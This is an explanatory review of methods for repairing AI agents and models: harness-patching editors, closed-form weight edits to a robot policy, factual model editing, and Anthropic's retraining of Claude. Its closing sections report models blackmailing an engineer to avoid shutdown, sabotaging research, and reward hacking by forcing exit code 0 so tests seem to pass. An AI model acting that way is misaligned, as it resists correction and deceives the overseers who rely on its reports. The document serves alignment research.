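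The lack of a held-out test makes comparisons with other systems unfair. Cao and colleagues compare their 100% with the 94.78% that Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning Progress and Feasibility*, and say their evaluation follows the same protocol. But Wen and colleagues' agent learned from 50 training tasks kept separate from the 134 test games to prevent leakage. The gap is only seven games, and learning from the test games could easily explain it.

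Kintsugi does have held-out results for MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, but they cover only new starting positions for the same tasks. Across 50 tasks, the agent succeeded in 2,466 of 2,500 attempts from the training positions and 2,458 of 2,500 from the new ones. This is good evidence that the rules don't depend on particular starting positions, but it doesn't show how they would do on a new task. Cao and colleagues did not use the version of MetaWorld that holds out whole tasks.

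*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent that edits its own weights between work sessions and has to confirm each edit on reserved practice tasks. The agent withdrew one edit that seemed to help in its own small tests because the reserved tasks did not confirm the gain. Over four sessions it kept only one edit, which raised the success rate from 41.6% to 45.2% on further tasks that played no part in the editing. This gain is much smaller than Kintsugi's, but it is better evidence of improvement in new situations.

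### Training a model to write patches

In *Harness-R1*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the editor itself by training a language model to edit an agent's harness. The harness is the software that gives the agent's model its information, passes on its actions and handles errors. The agent's weights stay the same.

The editor reads records of failures from a batch of tasks and writes a patch. The patch can add guidance at the start or before a decision, block or replace an action, or help the agent recover after a bad result. During training, the editor wrote eight patches for each batch, and the agent repeated the whole batch with each valid one. The editor's reward was the change in the agent's average score. That average included tasks the agent had originally completed, so breaking them lowered the reward.

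In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent often bought a product before choosing the required colour or size. One patch blocks the purchase until the agent has chosen every required option and the price is within budget. In a batch of ten tasks, complete successes rose from two to five. An ALFWorld patch raised wins from one to six out of ten, but the agent lost the only game it had previously won. Kintsugi's rule would have rejected this patch if that game had been in its protected set.

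Shao and colleagues then used the trained editor on 21 agents, 20 of which it had not worked with in training. They tested each agent on WebShop, ALFWorld and a set of database tasks, for 63 combinations. Success rates rose in 56, stayed the same in four and fell in three. For the 20 new agents, they rose in 53 of 60 combinations. The average gain for these agents was about 7 percentage points.

Two of the three falls amounted to one or two tasks out of 500 and could easily be due to chance. Some of the 56 gains were just as small. Two of the four unchanged results came from very small models that completed no WebShop tasks with or without a patch.

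### A general patch and a general patch-maker

The 63 combinations show that the editor can help new agents, but they don't show that its patches are general. The editor wrote new patches for each agent from that agent's own failures, and Shao and colleagues seem to have scored the patches on the same tasks that had produced those failures, as they did in their main experiment. An editor whose patches worked only on those tasks could still do very well on this test.

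Testing whether a patch is general requires keeping it fixed while changing the tasks or the agent. Shao and colleagues changed the tasks. They gave the editor ten failures from one benchmark, had it write a single patch, and tested the original agent with that patch on all the benchmark's other test tasks. They repeated this with three different sets of failures for each of three benchmarks. On the 1,270 other tasks, the success rate rose by an average of 8.9 percentage points. Including the tasks that had supplied the failures raised the average gain only to 9.2 points, so the patches did not depend much on those particular tasks. Patches from two much larger models without the editor's training lowered the success rate by an average of 4.3 and 0.4 points.

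Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, changed the agent as well. They edited harnesses using one small model's failures on training tasks, and kept an edit only if it raised that model's score on the same training batch. They then froze the harnesses and used them with 17 other models on new tasks. Success rates rose in 132 of 144 combinations of model and environment. Eight of the 144 involved the original model, so the other models improved in at least 124 of their 136. Each harness was still specific to one environment, because its edits dealt with that environment's tools and rules.

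How well a patch transfers also depends on how the new agent uses it. In tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-4o won about 40% of ALFWorld games without the finished rules, 50% with the rules in its prompt, and 98% when it could look them up with special tools.

A good record makes an editor's next patch more likely to be right, which raises *p* in the earlier formula, but the patch still needs its own test. When Shao and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash write ALFWorld patches, one patch cut the wins in a batch of ten games from seven to none. In games that required two objects, it forced the agent to put down the first too early, overriding decisions the agent had been getting right. Repeating the batch was enough to reveal the damage, but a protected set with no two-object games might not have revealed it.

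## Weight edits to a robot policy

In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) patched a robot policy that kept dropping a cube on the way to a bowl. They changed the neural network's weights directly, without retraining it, and tested the patch on 128 new runs and 15 other tasks. They also describe many edits that failed, which helps show when such patches work.

The policy is π0.5, developed by Physical Intelligence. It receives two camera images, the position of the arm and gripper, and a written instruction. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, interprets these inputs. A second network, called the action expert, uses the first network's internal state to produce the next 15 steps of arm movement, with a command to open or close the gripper at each step. The two networks have about 3.35 billion weights in total. All the tests took place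 in RoboLab, a simulator, on tasks that this version of π0.5 had never trained on.

### The dropped cube

When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", the unedited policy succeeded in 9 of 64 runs. In 63 runs it went for the cube first, grasped it, lifted it a few centimetres and usually let go well short of the bowl. When the cube reached the bowl first, the policy completed the task about seven times in nine, so it had the necessary skills.

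To find the cause, Abbas and Seraj took 21 recorded moments when the policy let go of the cube too early. They replayed each one with the same images, arm position and random noise, and changed only the instruction. When they gave the cube another name, the policy still released it all 21 times. When they moved "in the bowl" next to the cube, the policy released it only one to three times, depending on the exact wording. They concluded that the policy attached "in the bowl" to the wrong object and, while holding the cube, acted as if only the banana belonged in the bowl.

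The unedited policy succeeded in 22 of 32 runs when the instruction was "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", compared with 3 of 32 from the same starts under the original wording. This is strong evidence for the diagnosis, because only the instruction differed, and rewording it would not fix a weak grip or a badly judged distance.

The fault resembles goal misgeneralization in that π0.5, like the CoinRun agent, has the skills it needs but applies them to the wrong target. It differs because the CoinRun agent learned one wrong goal and pursued it everywhere, while π0.5 receives its goal as a sentence and maps this particular sentence to the wrong target.

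### How researchers learned to edit facts

The formula behind the patch comes from work on changing what language models state as fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model retrieves a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They disrupted the model's representation of the words "Space Needle", which tended to stop it from answering correctly, then restored its internal states one at a time. Restoring certain states in the middle layers helped most, and the important components there were the MLPs, small two-step networks inside each layer.

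The editing method ROME treats the second step of an MLP as a memory. The first step produces a list of numbers, the key, that represents the subject. The second step multiplies the key by a matrix of weights to produce another list, the value, that represents something known about the subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME calculates a change to the matrix that makes the old key produce a new value while disturbing other stored values as little as possible.

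ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced, inserts thousands together. Its change to a weight matrix is

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here *K*₁ contains the keys of the new facts, and *R* contains the differences between the values the researchers want and those the old weights produce. *C*₀ summarises the keys that the layer usually receives, and it penalises changes to how the layer handles common kinds of input. The superscript ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and ⁻¹ inverts a matrix. The formula is closed-form, meaning that a computer can calculate the answer directly instead of adjusting the weights little by little, although MEMIT still finds the wanted values by a gradual search.

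Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues also describe how to test such an edit. If the edit changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, the model should still output "baseball" when the question is reworded, but not when the question is about Kobe Bryant. The reworded question can serve as a held-out test and the question about Bryant as a regression test.

Early tests of model editing were too easy and overstated how well the edits worked. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used six methods to correct questions that the language model Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. Only 38.5% of the corrections held when the model had to answer normally, whereas earlier studies had reported about 96%. The success rate for the ROME method fell from 95.5% under the old scoring to 58.5%, and for MEMIT from 92.9% to 55.2%. The old scoring gave the model the correct preceding words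 before it produced each word of the answer, so one mistake could not lead to another. It also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, began with the expected "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd", which the old scoring would have ignored. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already reported that successive edits gradually damage other facts in the model.

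### Copying the effect of a better instruction

Abbas and Seraj use almost the same formula, but they don't have to search for the values they want. The policy already behaves properly under the explicit wording, so they copy the values from there. They call the method closed-form instruction distillation. It has four steps:

1. They take six recorded moments at which the policy dropped the cube, and run the network on each with the original wording and again with the explicit one.
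2. They choose 72 positions in the input that exist under both wordings. Of these, 40 cover the start of the prompt and the state of the robot, and 32 are areas of the camera images.
3. In each of the first 17 layers of the vision-language model, they record the key at each position under the original wording. They also measure how much more or less the layer adds to the network's running state there under the explicit wording.
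4. For each layer, they calculate a change to the MLP's second matrix that makes the old keys produce those differences, and add it to the weights.

The change for one layer is

Δ*W* = *K*ᵀ(*KK*ᵀ + λ*I*)⁻¹*V*.

- *K* has 72 rows, one for each position. Each row is a key of 16,384 numbers, averaged over the six moments.
- *V* also has 72 rows. Each is the difference the edit should produce at that position, a list of 2,048 numbers.
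- *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- λ is a small number, set to a thousandth of the average squared length of a key. It keeps the weight change small at the cost of a slightly inexact fit.
- Δ*W* is the resulting change to the weights.

The formula is easier to follow with one key *k* and one wanted difference *v*. An input *x* to the edited matrix then produces an extra output of

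(*x* · *k*) / (1.001 × *k* · *k*) × *v*,

where the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. If *x* equals *k*, the extra output is 99.9% of *v*. If *x* has nothing in common with *k*, so that *x* · *k* is zero, the edit has no direct effect. Anything in between receives part of the correction. The edit therefore has no on-off switch, and every task whose internal keys resemble the recorded ones will receive some of it, whether or not that helps.

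Abbas and Seraj's formula is MEMIT's with *C*₀ replaced by λ*I* and the keys written as rows instead of columns. It gives no special protection to the inputs a layer usually receives. They tried adding protection by including 160 keys from five other tasks and requiring the layer's outputs for those keys to stay the same. The policy then succeeded in 24 of 32 practice runs, compared with 25 of 32 without the extra keys.

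Changing how π0.5 processes images could correct a misread instruction because the representation of each part of an image can include information from the instruction, and the action expert uses those representations to choose a movement. In replay, an edit built from the 32 image areas alone removed all 21 early releases, while one built from the other 40 positions left 13.

In an earlier, simpler attempt, Abbas and Seraj found a direction in the network's internal state that tracked whether the wording favoured the cube or the banana, and pushed the image representations along it. This prevented none of the 21 releases. The direction was correlated with the mistake but did not cause it, much as the CoinRun agent's critic assigned value to a wall that the policy did not steer the agent towards.

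### The edited policy on new runs

In replay, the finished edit removed all 21 early releases. It did not change nine decisions in which the policy had correctly kept hold of the cube, or 19 from the later stage of fetching the banana. In 32 practice runs, the number of successes rose from 3 to 25. Abbas and Seraj then froze the edit and ran both versions of the policy from 128 new starts. The unedited policy succeeded in 27 runs and the edited one in 106. The edit turned 81 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures.

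A large change to the weights might have helped by accident, for example by making the gripper less likely to open. To check, Abbas and Seraj made an edit of the same size in the same layers but in random directions. The random edit succeeded in 9 of 64 runs, while the unedited policy succeeded in 13 and 9 of 64 in two sets of runs from the same starts. From those starts, the real edit succeeded in 50 runs, and the unedited policy with the explicit instruction succeeded in 57. The real edit therefore recovered most of the benefit of the explicit instruction.

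These runs were held out, since their results had no influence on the edit, but they varied only the start. The instruction was always the same sentence about a cube, a banana and a bowl, and none of the other 15 tasks seems, from its name, to involve an instruction of this form. The results don't show whether the edited policy would follow "put the spoon then the apple on the plate", which would be a better test of whether the edit corrected the misreading in general or only for the original sentence.

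The edit improved success on two other tasks, which Abbas and Seraj had not predicted. Success at picking up a pair of eyeglasses rose from 22 to 44 of 64 held-out runs, and success at placing a cube to the left of a bowl rose from 8 to 36 of 64. Success at placing the cube to the right of the bowl stayed at 0 of 32, so the edit did not improve the policy's understanding of spatial language in general.

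They suggest that the edit strengthens a general signal that the object in the gripper is the one to carry. Successful runs with the eyeglasses take longer after the edit, which is consistent with a policy that holds on and persists, but nobody has tested the explanation. If it is right, the edit does more than correct how the policy reads one sentence, and it could do harm in a task that requires the robot to let go early.

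Abbas and Seraj found no detectable harm on the remaining 13 tasks, which include placing the cube to the right. This evidence is limited because each comparison had only 16 or 32 pairs of runs, and unedited policies can score quite differently when rerun. In four of the 13 tasks, the unedited policy never succeeded, so the edit could not lower its success rate. The clearest regression tests were two easy tasks, putting a cube in a bowl and a banana on a plate, where the edited and unedited policies both succeeded in all 16 runs.

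The size of the edit depends on how it is measured. The full version changes 13.4% of the policy's stored weights, but the changes are typically small. Across the edited layers, the median change is 1.7% of the overall size of the layer's weights. A smaller version uses only the image areas and nine of the layers. It can be stored as 5.3 million numbers, or 0.16% of the policy's size, but adding it to the network still changes 7.4% of the weights. It raised the number of successes from 19 to 102 in 128 runs. On another 64 starts, it succeeded 41 times, compared with 55 for the full edit.

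Abbas and Seraj also wrote a program that carries out the procedure once a person supplies the working instruction. On the same task, the program used its own practice recordings to produce an edit that raised success from 8 to 36 of 64 new runs. They have not yet tried it on another task.

### Why edits near the motors did worse

Abbas and Seraj used the same six recorded moments and the same explicit wording to edit the part of the network that controls the gripper, where an engineer might expect a correction to stop it from opening. They put the correction in the action expert or in its output layer, which produces the final movement commands. They also tested an output edit that another editor had made independently. It is "gated", meaning that it takes effect mainly in states resembling the early releases.

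| Where the edit was made | Early releases left in replay (of 21) | Cube then banana (of 64) | Eyeglasses (of 32) | Cube left of bowl (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21 | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Vision-language model | 0 | 55 | 25 | 20 |
| Vision-language model and action expert | 0 | 43 | not run | not run |
| Action expert | 1 | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| Output layer | 2 | 0 | not run | not run |
| Output layer, gated | 0 | 30 | 12 | 1 |

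The problem is clearest with the ungated output edit, which pushed the gripper towards closing almost equally when the arm was carrying the cube and when it was reaching for the banana with an open gripper. In 94% of runs, the gripper closed during the first series of movements, before the arm had reached anything. The gated edit distinguished between the two situations, but it took effect only in states like those it was built from, which may be why it didn't help with the other tasks.

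The action expert scales down much of what its MLPs produce, so the correction had to be very large to have any effect, typically about as large as the existing weights. The correction also made the gripper close at the start of 52% of runs.

In the vision-language model, by contrast, a small edit was enough to change how the network represented the instruction. The unedited action expert then did nearly what it would have done under the explicit wording. At least for this fault, this supports placing the correction where the network first processes the good and bad inputs differently.

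The replay column would have been a poor guide to choosing among these edits. The ungated output edit removed 19 of 21 early releases in replay but failed in every run. Combining the edits to the vision-language model and the action expert matched the effect of the explicit wording most closely in replay, but succeeded less often than the edit to the vision-language model alone. Like the old scoring of fact edits, replay doesn't test how the policy performs after its own earlier actions have changed the situation. Replaying moments that the unedited policy handled well did give some warning about the ungated output edit, which closed the gripper in six of seven recorded approaches to the banana.

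### Seven editors working blind

Abbas and Seraj knew what they were looking for when they built their edit, so they tested whether others could find one without help. They gave one task to each of seven separate sessions of the AI model Claude Opus. The sessions had no access to each other's work, the paper or the web. Each could examine the network, replay recorded moments under other instructions and try up to two edits in practice runs before submitting one edit or leaving the policy unchanged. Abbas and Seraj scored each submitted edit on 64 starts that no editor had seen.

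One edit passed. The editor working on the cube and banana replayed 16 early releases with the instruction "Put the cube in the bowl", and the policy kept its grip in all 16. The editor then wrote the gated output edit in the table, which changes only 1,024 weights. Success rose from 11 to 27 of 64 runs, with 22 fixed and 6 broken.

Edits raised successes from 18 to 27 for the eyeglasses and from 8 to 11 for putting a mustard bottle in the left-hand bin, but neither gain was clearly more than chance. The other four editors submitted no edit. In one of their tasks, stacking a yellow block on a red one, the arm often reached for a Rubik's cube with a yellow face. Rewording the instruction didn't change this, even when the editor named a green block instead, so there was no working instruction to copy.

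One success in seven may understate what such editors can do. Abbas and Seraj cut the limit from three edits to two during the study, and long waits for the simulator led four editors to stop after one. The edit built for the banana task also turned out to help with placing the cube left of the bowl, and the editor assigned to that task had missed it. An editor's failure to find a useful edit is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

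### Corrected decisions without more success

After the study, the editor assigned to the three-cube stacking task had more time to build an edit it had proposed earlier. The robot usually stacked two cubes, then either closed its empty gripper in the air above them or pulled the top cube off again. The editor changed 3,072 weights so that one unit in the action expert would detect this situation and keep the gripper open.

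The edit removed a real mistake, as its author intended. In 32 practice runs, the number of times the gripper closed on air at the stack fell from 73 to 5, but successful runs rose only from 16 to 17. On 64 new starts, successes rose from 35 to 39. The edit fixed 17 of these runs and broke 13, so the gain could easily be chance. The robot now tended to reach the third cube and then fail to place it, and it still lacked the precision to finish the task.

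Two other tasks followed the same pattern in practice runs:

| Task | Behaviour the edit targeted | Before and after | Successes before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three cubes | closing the gripper on air at the stack | 73 times, then 5 | 16 of 32, then 17 of 32 |
| Mustard into the left bin | carrying the bottle to the left | 13 of 32 runs, then 30 of 32 | 6 of 32, then 9 of 32 |
| Pick up a flat box | turning the wrist to an angle that allows a grasp | 9 of 16 runs, then 16 of 16 | 0 of 64, then 0 of 16 |

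The mustard bottle kept slipping from the gripper, no matter which bin the arm was moving toward. The flat box was too long for the gripper at its usual angle, and none of ten edits produced a successful pickup.

All three edits would have looked successful if the test that revealed the error had measured only whether the faulty behaviour stopped. The Seaquest edit passed a test of this kind. Kohler and colleagues reported how often the submarine saved at least one diver, but not how well the agent played otherwise. A tester needs to measure both the targeted behaviour, to find out whether the edit works as designed, and the final outcome, to find out whether that was enough.

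Measuring both can also show that a score was lucky. Another Claude Opus session worked on the yellow block under stricter rules, which allowed an edit to break at most two runs. Its first edit raised success from 12 to 16 of 32 runs but was rejected because it broke four. The session had predicted that the edit would steer the arm towards the yellow block from the start, but found that it didn't. A half-strength version succeeded in 11 runs. The session then called its last attempt "effectively a lottery draw" and declined to make it.

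### When to edit and when to train

Abbas and Seraj conclude from these cases that one should edit the network if some input already makes it do the right thing, and train it if no such input exists. The dropped cube met the condition for editing because a better instruction already worked, but the flat box did not, because no wording could make the gripper wide enough for it.

Other experiments from November 2026 partly support the rule. They followed *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a post by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) in which the AI model GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small language model that kept getting stuck in loops while reasoning. Changing 0.016% of the weights raised the small model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The size of the gain suggests that the loops had kept the model from using ability it already had.

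*Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) reports a misreading similar to the dropped cube in another version of π0.5. The model could turn on a stove when asked in familiar words, but when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source" it picked up a plate. GPT-6 Astra changed the stored representations of 65 words and word fragments, moving each towards that of a familiar word such as "stove". On 765 reworded instructions that GPT-6 Astra had not seen, successes rose from 660 to 704. The edit fixed 48 runs and broke 4. Moving the same representations by equal distances in random directions didn't help. An earlier check on 200 held-out instructions had found no significant gain, but the larger test covered every held-out instruction. Two other editing sessions also produced improvements.

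Unlike Abbas and Seraj's edit, this one is guaranteed not to affect instructions that contain none of the 65 edited pieces. For those instructions, the network receives exactly the same numbers as before, so it chooses the same movements given the same images and random noise. Of the 765 tests, 430 used such instructions, and none of their outcomes changed.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 13 sessions on other faults, such as failing to recover from a failed grasp or to cope with a moved camera. In 12 of them, GPT-6 Astra withdrew its edit or proposed none. The one edit it kept did not significantly improve performance on held-out runs.

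A third group obtained results that fit the rule less well. Coelho and Solowjow (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, looked for situations in which π0.5 repeatedly got stuck, such as hovering above a bell without pressing it. Claude Opus 5.5 rewired two almost unused units in the action expert so that they responded to the stuck state and added a corrective movement. Three of five edits clearly worked in new scenes:

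| Task | Success before | Success after | Scenes fixed | Scenes broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer (200 scenes) | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 |
| Press a bell (300 scenes) | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Put objects in a basket (505 scenes) | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 |

Random edits of the same size had no consistent effect. When Coelho and Solowjow reversed the bell edit so that it raised the gripper rather than lowering it, successes in the first 100 scenes fell from 91 to 64. This is good evidence that the added downward movement caused the improvement.

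These edits are close to the motor output, where Abbas and Seraj's copied correction did poorly, and Coelho and Solowjow didn't start from an instruction that worked. But like the gated output edit, their edits respond to particular states. They also correct a different kind of fault. The hammer edit mostly helps the robot recover after missing the block, so it is more like the imagined turn-back rule for CoinRun than a fix for the original mistake. That may be enough for someone who only needs the robot to hit the block. Coelho and Solowjow report success only on the task each edit was written for, so their results don't show whether the added movements interfere with anything else.

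The rule also depends on what counts as "some input". Nobody had found a better instruction for picking up the eyeglasses or placing the cube to the left, yet the edit from the banana task helped with both. The unedited policy sometimes succeeded at these tasks, so it arguably did the right thing from some starting positions, but the same was true of stacking three cubes, where editing brought no clear gain. The half of the rule about training is even less certain, because Abbas and Seraj did not retrain the policy on any task where editing had failed.

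The method is useful in fewer situations than its success rates suggest. Anyone who knows the explicit instruction can give it to the robot, which worked at least as well as the edit. Editing the weights helps when the person deploying the robot cannot control how users phrase their requests, but then the edit has to work for many phrasings, not just the one tested. Abbas and Seraj studied a single version of one policy, entirely in simulation, and measured success on named tasks. They corrected how the policy interpreted one request, which is a much smaller change than replacing a goal that a policy pursues regardless of the request.

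## Retraining Claude after the blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic found that some of its Claude language models would blackmail a person to avoid a shutdown. It later retrained Claude on material written with that failure in mind. Retraining is not a hand edit, since nobody chooses which rule or weight to change. But this case allows a comparison that the edits to game and robot policies don't, because researchers tried both narrow and broad fixes for the same fault and checked both on something other than the test that had revealed it.

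### The blackmail test

In the test, a language model's only task is to read a fictional company's emails and send suitable replies. Its instructions also give it a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is about to wipe or replace it, and that Kyle, the engineer in charge of this, is having an affair. Lynch, Wright and colleagues, who published the test in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in up to 96% of runs. Leading models from other companies often did the same.

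*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of one model that chose blackmail because a shutdown would stop it from pursuing its goal. The model had already acknowledged that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail, so teaching it what blackmail is would not have helped.

They considered three possible causes. Claude's safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake (a misspecified reward). Some other part of its training might have generalized badly. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. In that first stage, a model learns from huge amounts of existing text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines.

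Kutasov and colleagues think a gap in Claude's safety training was largely responsible for the misbehavior. Nearly all of that training at the time consisted of conversations in which Claude used no tools, whereas in the blackmail test it acts on its own. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name, as if it were continuing a story about another machine, though it still misbehaved quite often under its own name. Further reinforcement learning also made the models behave better, which would be odd if that training had caused the fault.

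### Training on near-copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious fix of training Claude to resist temptation in scenarios built like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal sees an unethical way to achieve it. In one, an AI that assesses damaged propellers for fishing boats faces a contest with a rival system, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The researchers kept about 10,000 responses in which Claude resisted and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. These responses came to about 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

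They measured the effect on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Averaged over the three, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. (The 22% can't be compared with the earlier 96%, which was for a different model on blackmail alone.)

This is a small gain, given that every example showed an AI declining a very similar temptation. It was probably small because the responses often ignored the temptation and continued with the work, so they gave the model no reasoning to learn from.

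The researchers gave Claude extra instructions to improve the responses it wrote. The most effective set told it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They then deleted the instructions and trained the model on the responses alone, so that it would learn to respond this way without being told to. Abbas and Seraj's robot edit uses the same idea, although they calculated new weights instead of training them. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and with about 85 million tokens it fell to about 1%. The results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with only 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the better responses helped even when the number of examples was the same.

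On these three tests, the fault had almost disappeared. But training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour on Kutasov and colleagues' automated assessment, which covers a broader range of bad behaviour. The result was very close to what software repair researchers call an overfitting patch.

### Training on advice to users

In the broader treatment, a user could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and asks Claude what to do. Claude only gives advice, and has no tools and nothing at stake. A model trained on three million tokens of these conversations did as well on the three tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests. It also had the best overall score for misbehaviour in the broader assessment.

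The advice had to be good, however. Kutasov and colleagues produced it in stages:

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have, into short sections.
2. Claude wrote a user's question related to one section, then revised it.
3. Claude answered, with extra instructions to respond in line with the constitution.
4. Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

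The researchers left out some stages to find out which mattered. Misbehaviour was 2%, within the margin of error, when they skipped revising the question, and 19% when they skipped the final rewriting of the answer.

| What Claude Sonnet 4 trained on | Tokens | Misbehaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Near-copies, ordinary responses | about 30 million | 15% |
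| Near-copies, responses with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, responses with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | about 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, answers not rewritten | not stated | 19% |

Unrevised advice barely helped, so changing the subject of the examples was not enough. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from explanations of why an action is right than from demonstrations of the action. The data fit this conclusion, but rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways, such as making them more consistent with each other.

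The researchers describe the blackmail test as held out because none of the training conversations resembles it. But it was not held out by the stricter definition used for software patches. The researchers tried many versions of the training data and judged them by their scores on these tests, much as an engineer might write ten patches and keep the best. The broader assessment is better evidence that the advice data worked, provided the researchers did not also use its results to choose the data.

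### How a narrow fix spoils the test

Anthropic trained only two of its released models on the near-copies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training examples. Opus 4.5 was the first model to receive the broader training, and it scored 0% on the blackmail test and related tests.

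The two models had nearly the same result on the test that revealed the problem, but one behaved much better elsewhere. The comparison does not isolate the cause, because Opus is a larger model and Anthropic changed other parts of the training between the two. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better controlled and support the same conclusion.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that a narrow fix can leave developers worse off than no fix. A model that blackmails people in a test probably does other things its developers would want to know about, so the test can reveal a wider problem. Training the model on near-copies of the test stops it from failing the test but leaves most of the wider problem, so developers lose a way of detecting it.

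The formula for a passing patch shows how much they lose. In the earlier example, where half of the candidates were sound and one unsound candidate in ten passed, a pass meant a 91% chance of being sound. If training on near-copies lets 95% of the unsound models pass, the chance falls to 51%, and the test has become almost worthless. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Kutasov and colleagues think narrow training is sensible in some cases, such as training a model directly on a particular wording that tricks it into giving harmful answers. The relevant situations are then few, and the training examples can cover most of them.

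### Stories about well-behaved AI

If Claude had learned bad behavior from stories, training on better stories might correct it. Kutasov and colleagues took models that had completed only pretraining and trained them on two kinds of invented text: documents discussing Claude's constitution, and fiction in which an AI behaves admirably and the narrator describes its reasons. They did not write the stories to be about blackmail. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments on smaller models, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

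The models had not fully adopted the character they had read about. They answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions that asked "what do you think", and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less encouraging result. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, one on the same number about AIs that choose the wrong action, and one on neither. They then gave all three the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

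On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the three versions ranked in the expected order, and the model that had read about good AIs scored highest. The differences were smaller on questions less similar to the documents. On five of seven conversational tests, the model that had read about good AIs did about as well as the one that had read about bad AIs. In tasks where the models acted as agents, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three versions' averages did not differ significantly.

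Blackmail was one of the two exceptions among the conversation tests. The model that had read about good AIs behaved better on the blackmail test than the one that had read about bad AIs. The order was reversed on the other exception, a test of concern for human well-being. If the researchers had tested only blackmail, they would have concluded that the documents worked.

Training on documents about bad AIs also improved behaviour on the blackmail test, compared with using no documents. The OpenAI researchers suggest that the topic itself may help by making questions of AI behaviour more prominent to the model, however the AIs in the documents behave. Kutasov and colleagues compared their story-trained models with a baseline not trained on the stories, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of good examples from the effect of the topic.

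The experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Claude's constitution, and varied stories showing an AI's thoughts | Scenarios in which an AI chooses between a good and a bad action |
| Later training | Chat examples, then in some runs reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness | Reasoning, mathematics and coding, with no safety training |
| Main evidence | Blackmail and similar tests, questions about the constitution, a broad automated assessment | Multiple-choice questions, seven conversation tests, agent tasks |

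OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents alone. Anthropic found that its documents and its later safety training worked better together, so OpenAI's design may have removed the stage at which the documents help most. The amount of text is a less likely explanation because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, although its researchers say even this may have been too little. The reasons given in Anthropic's documents cannot alone explain the difference, because OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI rejected the alternative. OpenAI's result applies to one set of documents and one training process, but it shows that training on stories of good behaviour does not reliably improve behaviour in realistic tasks.

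### Safety training that covers only conversation

Another experiment at Anthropic supports the idea that safety training can leave a gap between how a model behaves in conversation and how it acts. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately produced a badly behaved model. They first taught it ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit with code 0 so that the tests appear to pass. (GenProg had produced the same trick in PHP.) They then trained it on real coding tasks where such cheating earned a reward.

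The model learned to cheat, which is called reward hacking. It also began to do things nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code and cooperating with people who had harmful aims. The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, using prompts that looked like conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in similar tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Anyone who had tested it only by talking to it would have thought the training had worked.

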